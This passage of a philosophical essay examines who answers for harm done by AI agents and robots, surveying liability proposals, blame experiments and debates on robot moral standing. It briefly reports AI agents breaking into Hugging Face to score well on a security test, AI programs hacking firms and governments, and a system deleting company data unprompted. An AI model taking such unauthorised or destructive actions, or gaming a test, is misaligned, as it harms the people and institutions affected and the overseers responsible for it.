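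Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention never breaks in existing systems, and that it would break only if a machine replaced all its goals with ones that owed nothing to human input. This may be true, but it proves less than it seems to. Hilbert quotes Elizabeth Anscombe, who called it nonsense to deny that you intend the means you take to your chosen end. The engineers chose quick deliveries as an end, but the robot took the corner at speed, and the dispute is about whether its means count as theirs. In practice Hilbert's method relies mainly on foreseeability, so in the mirror case the chain leads back to people whose share of the fault may be close to zero. The chain still has some use, because it tells the visitor whom to ask.

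The layers are also hard to separate in the case of the household robot. It learns from the couple's reactions, so when they react impatiently, they are both using the robot and training it. Hilbert acknowledges that the layers affect one another and that courts can't simply derive precise percentages of responsibility from them. When several parties cause one indivisible harm, each may have to pay for all of it.

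Proving any of this is expensive. Hilbert suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows otherwise. For long supply chains, the article points to the American rules on polluted land and to the pooled insurance of nuclear operators. It also mentions the American vaccine compensation fund, which makes about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. (Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and says so in the article.)

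### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School and his colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph use dogs as the starting point for a scheme that sorts AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. "Domesticated" means roughly that somebody controls the agent and can answer for it. Weinstock explains the scheme in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

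| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot that offers a wrong discount | Fox: an agent that spreads rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* compares AI agents without owners to wolves, since someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue, while someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner. It adds that medieval English people tolerated foxes but exterminated wolves. Weinstock and his colleagues want regulators to keep ownerless agents away from anything dangerous rather than eliminate them. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and what it is allowed to do. For agents that nobody can trace,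 he suggests a legal status like a company's, backed by insurance pools or compensation funds. This has the same problem as electronic personhood, because somebody has to provide the money.

Weinstock's team has been studying the Charter of the Forest, which the royal council issued in 1217, though Weinstock dates it to the twelfth century. To stop dogs in the royal forests from chasing the king's deer, the charter had officials cut three claws from each forefoot, and it fined owners who had not had this done. It is a fairly good precedent for limiting what a dangerous agent can do, but a poor one for compensating the people it injures.

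The household robot is like a dog that is heavy or strong enough to hurt someone, but a breeder has no control over a puppy once it has gone to its new home, whereas the robot's maker can change its behaviour overnight with an update. The couple own the robot, but the company controls most of what makes it dangerous. Hilbert's layers fit this situation better than the dog comparison because they don't require us to choose a single owner.

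The two proposals disagree mainly about whether wolves exist. Weinstock imagines agents that direct other agents through thousands of layers until nobody can connect cause and effect, and others that keep running after their owners have forgotten them. Hilbert would say that human intentions still lie behind such agents. Both sides discuss an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's software agents broke into the platform Hugging Face to score well on a security test. Harvard Magazine presents it as one version of the wolf scenario. Hilbert points out that the operator had switched off safeguards and given the agents the goal of a high score. Hilbert has the better argument on this case, since everyone now knows whose agents they were, which makes them pit bulls rather than wolves.

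An unbroken chain of responsibility is of little use to a victim who can't trace it. If an agent's owner hides or the records no longer exist, the victim can't hold anyone responsible in practice, whatever the philosophy of intention implies. Tags that identify an agent's owner, as dog tags do, would help, and so would a record in a household robot of who was steering it and when.

### Paying without being to blame

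The law can make people pay for harm that nobody would blame them for. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial about AI companies, gives the example of a tiger that bites a neighbour. Its owner has to pay however well she trained and guarded it, because she chose to keep a dangerous animal. The editorial quotes the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers applied the same strict standard to early aviation. It also mentions that AI companies have admitted that their programs hacked or tried to hack private firms and public institutions, including the American and Australian governments. Such an admission is one way to answer for a software agent, but it doesn't establish whether anyone at the company was careless or who should pay.

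Someone can also deserve blame without being legally liable. Suppose the couple's neighbour had noticed for weeks how fast the robot took the corner, but said nothing when she saw the visitor walking towards it. She would deserve some reproach, but in most places she would owe no compensation, because the law rarely requires bystanders to warn anyone.

Even where blame and liability fall on the same parties, they divide differently. A jury's percentages must add up to 100, so Tesla's share would have been smaller if McGee had been drunk as well as distracted, though its conduct would probably have been just as wrong. Punitive damages come closer to moral blame because they depend on how badly the company behaved, but they are also meant partly to deter other companies.

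The law sometimes makes it harder for people to take moral responsibility for an accident. In California, a plaintiff can't use someone's expression of sympathy after an accident as evidence of liability, but can use an admission of fault. A cautious company lawyer will therefore let the managers send the visitor their sympathy but advise them not to mention the speed limit they rejected.

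## Whom do people blame when a robot does harm?

A court can't assign the household robot any share of the fault because it isn't a legal person, but the visitor may still blame it. Psychologists and philosophers have tested how readily people blame machines, usually by asking participants to read a short story about an accident or a crime and rate blame. Experiments in which a robot does something to the participants are rarer.

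### The robot that withheld a prize

For *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates spend 15 minutes, one at a time, with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Each student did a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize, which Robovie scored wrongly, denying them the money. In 50-minute interviews, 26 of the students (65 per cent) said that Robovie was at least partly to blame. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). On average, the students held Robovie less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine.

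These students had met the robot and had a prize at stake, so their answers are probably a better guide to real anger than ratings of a story. But 40 undergraduates are a small sample, and Time reported that people in another room were controlling Robovie. The students were therefore much like a guest who can't tell that a worker with a headset is steering the household robot. Their answers are evidence about how people react to a machine that seems to act by itself.

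### People and machines in the same situation

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues gave participants a dilemma set in a coal mine. Four miners in a runaway train will die unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. In some versions a repairman decides, and in others a repair robot does. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing.

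So people may blame a robot more or less than a human depending on what they expect of each, which could explain why other comparisons disagree. Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti used real cases in which AI systems had violated moral norms, and their participants judged the systems less harshly than humans. *Road rage against the machine*, an article on driverless cars, cites research in which people blamed intelligent machines more than humans for identical harm. Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in *Who's to Blame?* and found that blame depended on whether the agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was human.

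These results are compatible if people apply different norms to humans and machines. A driver who fails to see a pedestrian in fog may have done all we expect of a driver, but we might expect a car with radar to detect her.

### When a person and a machine share control

The household robot sometimes drives itself and sometimes has a worker steering it. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in 2020, using stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who can intervene, and either may be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

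The Uber crash in Tempe fits that last description, since the software and the safety driver both failed. The experiment suggests that the public would tend to blame the driver even if the company did nothing to shift blame onto her.

People may blame a person who never touched the controls. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame humans more if they know that a human could in theory have taken over. A company could therefore make its robot seem less to blame by adding a manual mode that nobody has time to use.

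Adding another person to the story also changes who gets the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human user lower ratings when the story also included a developer, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored its evaluation results for profit or had never run the evaluations. Meier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were people or machines. So it is unclear whether blaming the household robot would reduce the blame on its makers.

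### A war crime in three countries

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and kept the 307 who passed their checks (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

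Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility before moral responsibility so that participants would distinguish between the two.

The participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they assigned moral responsibility differently. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

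| Difference in moral responsibility | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot rated higher than AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General rated higher for sending the AI than for sending the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

EMEX2's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the middle in Japan, although Sparrow had expected people to resist calling a robot morally responsible. The average for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, because the general's higher rating offset the machine's lower one.

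In Kneer and Christen's study, participants held the general more responsible when he sent the machine, EMEX2, than when he sent a human pilot. For the general, this contradicts their remark that people partly excuse the humans higher up the chain of command when a machine is involved. He was still held less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. An officer who wanted to avoid blame would therefore do best to send another person, next best to send a machine, and worst to fly the mission himself.

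Kneer and Christen think their results support Danaher's worry about a retribution gap. The results show that people look for someone or something to hold responsible, but Kneer and Christen asked participants about responsibility, not about whether anybody should suffer. EMEX2 also makes its own decisions in the story, so some participants may simply have accepted that premise. Kneer and Christen acknowledge that all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies with educated populations, and that other scenarios need testing.

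### Punishment that nobody expects to work

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, did ask about punishment. They gave 3,315 people in the United States a story about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either autonomously or under supervision. Participants gave ratings on a four-point scale, here numbered from 0 to 3:

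| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

It made almost no difference whether the machine had a body. Autonomous agents got somewhat higher ratings for responsibility and punishment than supervised ones.

The participants who had read about a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average they doubted that it would deter machines from future offences (−0.75) or provide retribution (−0.89). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay a fine. That opposition is a problem for the idea of electronic persons. They were more optimistic that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). Lima and colleagues got similar results from a smaller, demographically representative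 sample of 244.

Individual participants may be more consistent than the averages make them look. Those who thought punishment would deter machines tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34), and a significant number of participants wanted none at all. But Lima and colleagues say that most participants wished to punish the machine whether or not punishment would work.

How much participants wanted to punish the machines had practically no correlation (−0.02) with their belief that machines can reform. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that people may really want to reform the machine, as the visitor would if by "punish it" they meant "make sure it never does that again". Participants may instead have wanted to express that the act was wrong, as the townspeople of Falaise perhaps did when they hanged the sow. Besides blaming the machine, participants held the people and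 companies associated with it responsible and thought they deserved punishment too.

### Where the machine's share goes

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people reassign a machine's share of the fault if a machine can't legally be at fault. In the study, 199 American mock jurors each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a company's data. They first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself, then divided it again among the first three only.

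Of the participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36 per cent blamed the system in at least one case. One wrote that it deserved the most blame because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the system, the victim, the user or both ended up with a larger share, which would not have happened if the company had taken over the system's whole share. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because everyone's share grows if jurors scale up the remaining percentages to make 100. Even after allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found that blame had shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases.

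One mock juror's figures for a leaked manuscript show how far the blame can move:

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI system included | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Without it | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The company's share of the blame fell even though the fault the juror had to reassign was that of the company's own product. If the loss were $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, the victim would get $15,000 less than if the company had taken on the machine's share. In the hallway case, jurors who couldn't blame the robot might decide that the visitor should have looked before she stepped out.

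That is only a guess about robots, since none of the four cases involved one. The participants also decided alone and online, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and argue with each other. Still, the results suggest that judges should tell jurors who is responsible for the machine's part in the accident, not only that the machine can't be at fault.

### Does blame depend on seeing a mind?

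Research on *mind perception* offers one explanation of why people blame machines. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked about 2,000 people to compare the minds of various characters, including a baby, a dog, God and the robot Kismet. The answers varied along two dimensions, *agency*, which includes planning and self-control, and *experience*, which includes feeling pain and pleasure. (Agency in this sense requires much less than moral agency.) People thought that the baby had a lot of experience but little agency, that God had a lot of agency but little experience, and that Kismet had some agency but hardly any experience. The more agency a character seemed to have, the more people thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death.

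If this is right, people should blame a robot more when it seems better at planning and controlling itself, even if they think it feels nothing. Some evidence supports this prediction. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or an AI system knowingly risks causing substantial harm. Kneer and Christen cite such work as a sign that people may attribute recklessness to machines. Caleb Furlough and colleagues found that people blamed a robot almost as much as a human if they read that it was autonomous, but only about as much as environmental factors if they read that it wasn't.

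Other results fit the theory less well. Lima's participants wanted to punish machines they thought were barely aware of what they had done. Nguyen and colleagues found only very weak correlations between blaming the AI system and seeing agency (0.12) or experience (0.11) in AI, and neither was clearly different from zero. But their questions about agency and experience covered the AI systems that participants use every day, not the ones in the stories. Someone might think her own chatbot has no mind and still imagine that a system that deletes a company's files has one.

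*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) describes a more indirect connection between seeing a mind in a machine and blaming it. Participants blamed each party based on whether they thought it had an obligation to prevent the mistake and the capacity to do so. Seeing a mind in a machine could make people think it has that capacity. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that people simply blame whatever has a mind, because someone can think a robot can brake without thinking much about its mental life.

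### Robots with a gender

A robot's voice and body also make it resemble a particular kind of person. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that this may affect how people react to its mistakes, and that these reactions may carry over to human beings. They discuss several experiments by others but didn't run their own. In one, male participants preferred an apologetic voice assistant when its voice was female rather than male. In another, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same.

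These experiments support the argument only indirectly, because people can like a robot and still blame it. The results are also inconsistent, since several researchers found that giving a robot a gender didn't improve how people saw it.

Stedtler and Leventi also suggest that people may blame a woman for not helping a struggling robot but praise a man who does help. Researchers could test this quite easily by showing participants a video in which the household robot gets stuck and a man or a woman walks past it. Participants would then rate how much that person was to blame when someone later trips over the robot.

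### Scapegoat or symptom?

In 2023 the families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. They alleged that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing its error rate was 90 per cent. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the decisions. Killoran and Park (2026) use the case in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* to ask what we should make of people who blame the algorithm.

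The usual answer is that they are scapegoating, which means moving blame onto a less powerful or less culpable target and so protecting those with more power. Killoran and Park agree that AI systems can't be responsible and that companies may hide behind them. But they think public blame can still contain information about what went wrong, and they distinguish three kinds of complaint:

- *Ignorance*, as when someone says she has no idea how the system works, suggests that its designers should make it more transparent.
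- *Diminished control*, as when someone says the system wouldn't let her intervene, suggests that it has taken over decisions that people should make.
- *Condemnation*, as when someone says the system should never have been allowed to do this, suggests that it has violated a moral or safety standard.

All three could come up after the accident in the hallway. The couple might say they had no idea their impatience made the robot faster. The worker might say the robot gave her only a second to react, and the visitor might say nobody should sell a machine that runs into people. Each may be blaming the robot, but an investigator would check something different for each complaint.

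This is a sensible way to use complaints, although Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and presents no new data. Blame is a good diagnostic signal only if it varies with the causes of accidents. The experiments suggest that it also varies with things that have little to do with the cause, such as whether a manual mode exists. A company could also reduce complaints without making anything safer. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* reports that people blamed an AI system less when its workings were more transparent, so explaining why a robot hurries might reduce complaints even if the robot keeps moving just as fast.

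People can blame a scapegoat and still provide useful information. The railway jury at Sonning applied an odd rule that treated objects as guilty, but the jurors had noticed a real danger in where the company put its third-class coaches.

### From blaming robots to blameworthy robots

On theories that make responsibility depend on facts about the agent, such as what it knew and controlled, the experiments can't show that a robot is blameworthy, just as a survey in which most people called whales fish wouldn't make them fish. The experiments can still show that people would be likely to make a mistake about whether a robot is blameworthy. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, compares our retributive intuitions about robots to implicit biases and thinks we should take responsibility for having these intuitions.

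Kneer and Christen overstate the agreement among philosophers when they say that nobody defends blaming robots. Gogoshin and Tigard had already argued that robots could be responsible in at least some ways.

The experiments matter more for theories that base responsibility on human practices, including those that start from Strawson's reactive attitudes. Defenders of these theories could easily have excluded robots if people had found it absurd to blame EMEX2. People didn't, so the defenders need to explain why the reaction was unfitting or accept that some robots may be responsible. They can't just count the reactions, because reactive attitudes can reflect who has power instead of who did wrong, as Stedtler and Leventi point out. For example, if people blamed a robot more for the same mistake because it had a woman's voice, the robot wouldn't be any guiltier.

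A better test might be whether people still blame a robot once they know how it works. Stedtler and Leventi cite research by Andrew Monroe and Malle in which people changed their judgments of blame when they got new evidence. For Robovie, the test would be how many of the 26 students still blamed the robot after meeting the people who were controlling it from the other room.

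## Can a robot be wronged?

If a man kicks a couple's household robot down the stairs, he wrongs the couple. A neighbour who sees him do it might also object that he wronged the robot, or that a man who takes out his temper on a thing with arms and a voice is getting used to hurting people. Only the first objection implies that the robot has moral standing. Kantians distinguish duties *to* a being from duties *regarding* it. A museum guard, for example, has duties regarding a painting but owes them to the museum and its visitors.

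### What could give a robot standing?

Loh's survey, *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, names each theory of moral standing after what it puts at the centre. The last three columns of this table apply the theories to a dog, an oak tree and the household robot.

| What counts for its own sake | Name of the view | Dog | Oak | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | Anthropocentrism | No | No | No |
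| Beings that can suffer | Pathocentrism | Yes | Probably not | Only if it can feel |
| Living things | Biocentrism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nature as a whole, or everything in it | Physiocentrism | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Things that can learn | Mathenocentrism | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Anyone who holds that only human beings count morally, and so that no robot ever will, has to explain why membership of a species matters so much. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) starts from the premise that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must account for it. If a machine had the same hopes, fears and friendships as the people around it, the article says, it would be "noxious bigotry" to count it for less because of its species. The article also doubts that anyone can rule out such machines for good. Even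 John Searle and Roger Penrose, perhaps the best-known sceptics about AI, allow that a future system built very differently from twentieth-century computers might be as conscious and creative as we are.

Another proposed relevant difference is that engineers can copy a machine, so losing one matters less. The article replies that some machines might depend on processes too fragile to copy, and that uniqueness matters less than the objection implies. That seems right, because kicking a person down the stairs would still hurt them even if someone could make a copy of them.

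Biocentrists think that a drought is bad for an oak even though the oak feels nothing. The oak grows and heals itself whether or not anyone wants it to. A flat battery could be called bad for a robot, but only in the sense that it is bad for a torch when somebody wants light. Physiocentrism might include robots if we count metal and plastic as parts of nature, as we do the branches in a beaver's dam. But it would then include spoons too, so it would give us no special reason to be careful with robots.

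The ability to suffer is the most convincing of these grounds. It explains why newborns and dogs count morally and cars don't. If the robot could suffer, kicking it for fun would be wrong whatever it was made of.

### A spam filter that learns

Loh's own suggestion is mathenocentrism, named after a Greek word for learning. In one passage, Loh gives intrinsic value to whatever someone controls or programs, or whatever can learn "in a specific way". Taken literally, that would include a washing machine, because someone programs it. The paper's narrower conclusion mentions only creatures that can learn. Robots that learn would have functional morality and intrinsic value, while simpler robots would have only a high instrumental value.

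If learning from experience gives a thing value for its own sake, then an ordinary spam filter has such value. A simple filter counts how often each word appears in junk mail and in wanted mail, and uses the counts to sort new messages. When a user moves her dentist's reminder out of the junk folder, the counts change, and the next reminder gets through. The filter has learned from experience. She would therefore destroy something valuable for its own sake by changing her email provider, and a colleague who secretly marked all her invoices as junk would wrong the filter as well as her. I doubt that anyone believes either of these things.

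Loh could try to exclude the filter because its algorithm is determined, meaning that it always classifies the same message the same way if the counts are the same. But the filter does learn, and classifying doubtful messages at random wouldn't make it any more valuable.

The remaining phrase, "in a specific way", could mean that learning counts only if it matters to the learner, as it does when a puppy burns its nose and avoids the stove from then on. But then the puppy's pain gives it standing, as pathocentrism already holds. Learning doesn't seem necessary for standing either, since a man with brain damage who can't form new memories can still be wronged.

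Learning might still be evidence that a machine feels something. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) suggests that some agents that learn from a reward function, including some robots of the time, may be "marginally sentient". It argues that since animals deserve ethical consideration, artificial learners that resemble them do too. The household robot, which learned to hurry from months of hurried use, could be one of these learners. A high score reinforces its behaviour somewhat as a biscuit reinforces a dog's in training. But the spam filter's counts also steer its behaviour, and nobody thinks it minds being wrong, so the resemblance is weak evidence of feeling at best.

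### If it behaves like a dog

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face from the company Hanson Robotics. Sarah Porter, who founded the World AI Summit, joked about putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and asking for the same news coverage. Her joke assumes that a humanlike performance can't give a machine moral standing. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues that it can:

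1. If a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a being that most people agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

A robot is "roughly performatively equivalent" to another being if it consistently behaves like that being. The match only has to be rough because even two people don't behave in exactly the same way. What we owe the robot depends on what it behaves like. If it behaves like a dog, we owe it what we owe dogs, which might mean that we shouldn't damage it, erase its memories or switch it off without a very good reason.

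Danaher calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. It is a claim about evidence, not about what minds are. An ethical behaviourist can agree that dogs matter because they are sentient, but will add that we know this only from what we observe, since we can't look directly into anyone's mind. Even a neuroscientist who links a pattern of brain activity to pleasure had to ask somebody in the scanner how it felt. On this view, we should therefore treat a philosophical zombie, which behaves like any other person but feels nothing, as a person. When a reviewer asked about a *confirmed* zombie, Danaher replied that nobody could have evidence good enough to outweigh how it behaved.

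Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, quotes a principle central to ethical behaviourism. If two beings behave in roughly the same way, and we think this behaviour grounds our duties to one of them, we must either accept the same duties to the other or reconsider our duties to the first. Someone who would kick a robot dog but not a real one has to explain what justifies treating them differently.

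Smids answers that we know how the robot came to behave that way. Suppose a manufacturer puts a switch in a toy dog's paw and connects it to a recording of a yelp. If I tread on a real dog's paw and it yelps, the best explanation is that the dog is in pain, whereas the best explanation of the toy's yelp is that the manufacturer wanted it to make that sound. The two sounds may be identical, but only the dog's is good evidence of pain. Smids therefore counts the robot's design and the designer's intentions as evidence, along with how the robot's insides compare with an animal's.

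Another of Smids's examples is a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and wags its tail like a dog when someone speaks kindly to it. It doesn't behave like any one animal, so if ethical behaviourism is a comparison between species, there is nothing to compare the robot with. But if a robot dog with the same processors had moral standing, this robot would too, so resemblance to an animal matters only as a sign of something else, such as the ability to feel.

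Danaher asks for consistent behaviour, so a recorded yelp alone would not be enough. The household robot might also limp afterwards, avoid the stairs and flinch when the brother came back, and its language model could describe the pain in detail. But the model learned to write from an enormous amount of text by people who have felt pain, so it would probably produce a convincing description whether or not it felt anything, which makes the description weaker evidence of pain.

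Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour because instruments can record it. This seems to grant most of what Smids's objection requires, because engineers can also inspect a robot's code and circuits. If they find the recording, the robot is no longer equivalent to a dog in everything we can observe. Including such evidence makes the theory more plausible, but it removes much of the simplicity that makes the theory attractive. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* treats ethical behaviourism as a form of "minimalism".

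Only some discoveries about what is inside a robot would affect whether it can be wronged. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines TJ, a visitor from space who speaks English and gets on well with people. Semler asks whether we should change our minds about TJ's moral agency if its brain turned out to consist of gummy worms, or of tiny people in a control room. We can ask the same question about whether TJ could be wronged. The gummy worms might be irrelevant, but the tiny people would be very relevant because TJ's cries might be theirs. Likewise, when the worker with the headset shouts "ouch" through the household robot's speaker, nobody should conclude that the robot is in pain.

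### How sure do we have to be?

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked about the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, which includes feeling pleasure and pain. The survey was about AI systems in general and not robots in particular. These were the median answers:

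| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that they will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that they will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that they never will | 10% | 25% |
| Confidence needed before giving a system some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

Individual answers varied widely. Both groups also gave only a 60 per cent chance that we would be able to tell if an AI system had such experience.

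If we take the medians at face value, neither group expects to be confident enough in 2034 to give AI systems any moral consideration. By 2100 the researchers just pass their own threshold, and the public still falls short. (Even this is generous to the robot in the hallway, because some AI system might have feelings without that robot having any.)

A threshold of about two thirds seems too high for all purposes. A demolition crew wouldn't knock down a house if there was a 10 per cent chance that a child was inside. Dreksler and colleagues cite Robert Long, Thomas Metzinger and Jonathan Birch, among others, for the argument that a realistic possibility of experience is enough reason to consider a system's welfare and reduce the risks to it. But nobody knows how to check a robot for experience the way the crew can check the house for a child.

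Caution about wronging robots can also harm people. Smids mentions that children and adults might spend too much time and energy caring for a machine, and that someone might even risk her life to save one. *The Full Rights Dilemma* considers machines that may or may not be persons. If we give them full rights, we may sacrifice real people's interests for things that have none, but if we refuse, we may be killing or enslaving persons. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza recommend that companies avoid building machines whose moral standing is unclear.

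Modest precautions make sense for the household robot. We have little reason to think it feels anything, so the couple shouldn't put a friend at risk to rescue it from a fire. But the maker can leave out recorded cries that convey no useful information, and investigate if the robot starts avoiding things and its engineers can't explain why. These steps take little effort and would make it easier to notice real evidence of suffering.

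### Does an agent have to be able to suffer?

The philosopher Steve Torrance described a position in 2008 on which no robot could do wrong unless it could also be wronged. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, sets out this *organic view* in order to reject it. The view has five parts:

1. There is a crucial divide between organisms and mere machines.
2. Only an organism, whether natural or artificially synthesised, can have moral standing of its own.
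3. Moral thinking and feeling grew out of the biological history of humans and perhaps other species.
4. Only beings that can feel can be objects of moral concern or of moral appraisal.
5. Only organisms can really feel.

Torrance was sympathetic to the view but didn't quite endorse it. To support the fourth part, he asks us to imagine a machine that recognises which beings have feelings and works out how its actions will affect them, but feels nothing. He thinks it would lack *empathic rationality*, the ability to identify with others' experiences and use this in deciding what to do. Véliz's argument about moral zombies is very similar. The organic view adds an account of why machines don't feel. Organisms build and maintain themselves and have a drive to survive, whereas people build and maintain machines.

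Tollon objects that plants and single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, and that it would be a stretch to say they have experiences. This shows that self-maintenance isn't enough for feeling, but defenders of the organic view can accept that and claim only that feeling requires self-maintenance. Tollon's better objection is that nobody has shown why feeling requires this particular kind of history, or why it couldn't arise in a machine some other way. He also complains that the view gives no clear criterion for sentience. People readily call apes sentient but hesitate over molluscs, and their judgment seems to be affected by how much an animal looks like us.

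Tollon argues that moral agents don't have to be moral patients. He defines agency by what a system does, and concludes that a machine could be responsible even if it couldn't appreciate being punished. He thinks machines may conceivably become patients one day, but already are moral agents or will be very soon. Loh took the opposite view of existing robots in the same year, but they disagree partly because they use the terms differently. Loh uses "patient" loosely, and Tollon requires much less for functional agency than Loh does for responsible agency. Semler, who thinks moral agency doesn't require consciousness, takes no position on how agency and patiency are related.

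Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a being that has never felt anything can understand what it means to hurt someone. Whether Torrance or Tollon is right depends largely on the answer. The organic view leaves more room for artificial beings than it appears to, because somebody might one day synthesise an organism that feels.

The people Dreksler and colleagues surveyed came close to a third combination, in which a being that can feel has to answer for what it does but can claim very little in return, much like a Roman slave. Strong majorities thought that AI systems, if they had subjective experience, should be accountable for their actions and treat others well. Respondents were divided on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for the systems' own sake, and support was lowest for giving them autonomy or civil rights such as the vote.

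### Kant's dog

Suppose that the robot feels nothing and has no standing. There may still be something wrong with kicking it, beyond the cost of repairs.

Kant thought that we have no duties to animals, but he condemned cruelty to them. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argued that it dulls our sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a disposition that helps us treat other people well. Avoiding such cruelty is a duty that we owe to ourselves. The same section condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature that feel nothing at all. Applied to robots, the argument might go like this:

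1. Cruelty to something lifelike makes people less sensitive to suffering.
2. People ought to preserve this sensitivity, for their own sake or for others'.
3. So they ought not to be cruel to lifelike robots, whatever the robots feel.

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, has used reasoning of this kind to support legal protection for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. In Loh's summary, Darling holds that people are more likely to remain "human" if robots have rights. Blay Whitby issued a "call to arms" in 2008 for a debate about principles, laws and designs to prevent the abuse of robots. According to *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, he dismissed concerns about whether robots were sentient and was interested in what people do to them as inanimate objects.

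Critics of Kant point out that his argument gives the wrong reason for being kind to dogs. If a man took a pill that stopped cruelty from affecting his character, torturing a dog would still be terrible. The same test supports Kant's argument when applied to a robot that feels nothing. If the man took the pill and beat his own robot in private, upsetting nobody, it is much less obvious that he would have done anything wrong.

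Virtue ethicists judge actions partly by the character they express, so for them beating a robot could be bad in itself, and not only because of what it may lead to. Suppose a man has his robot beg for mercy in his former wife's voice and beats it every evening, but is pleasant to everyone at work and always will be. His enjoyment is still cruel, and most of us would think worse of him if we found out. In a 2021 article, Sparrow accepted that the way people treat robots can show real vice, but denied that kindness to robots shows real virtue. This asymmetry is plausible, because someone who relishes pretend suffering already has an ugly desire, while someone who is kind to a machine hasn't helped anybody.

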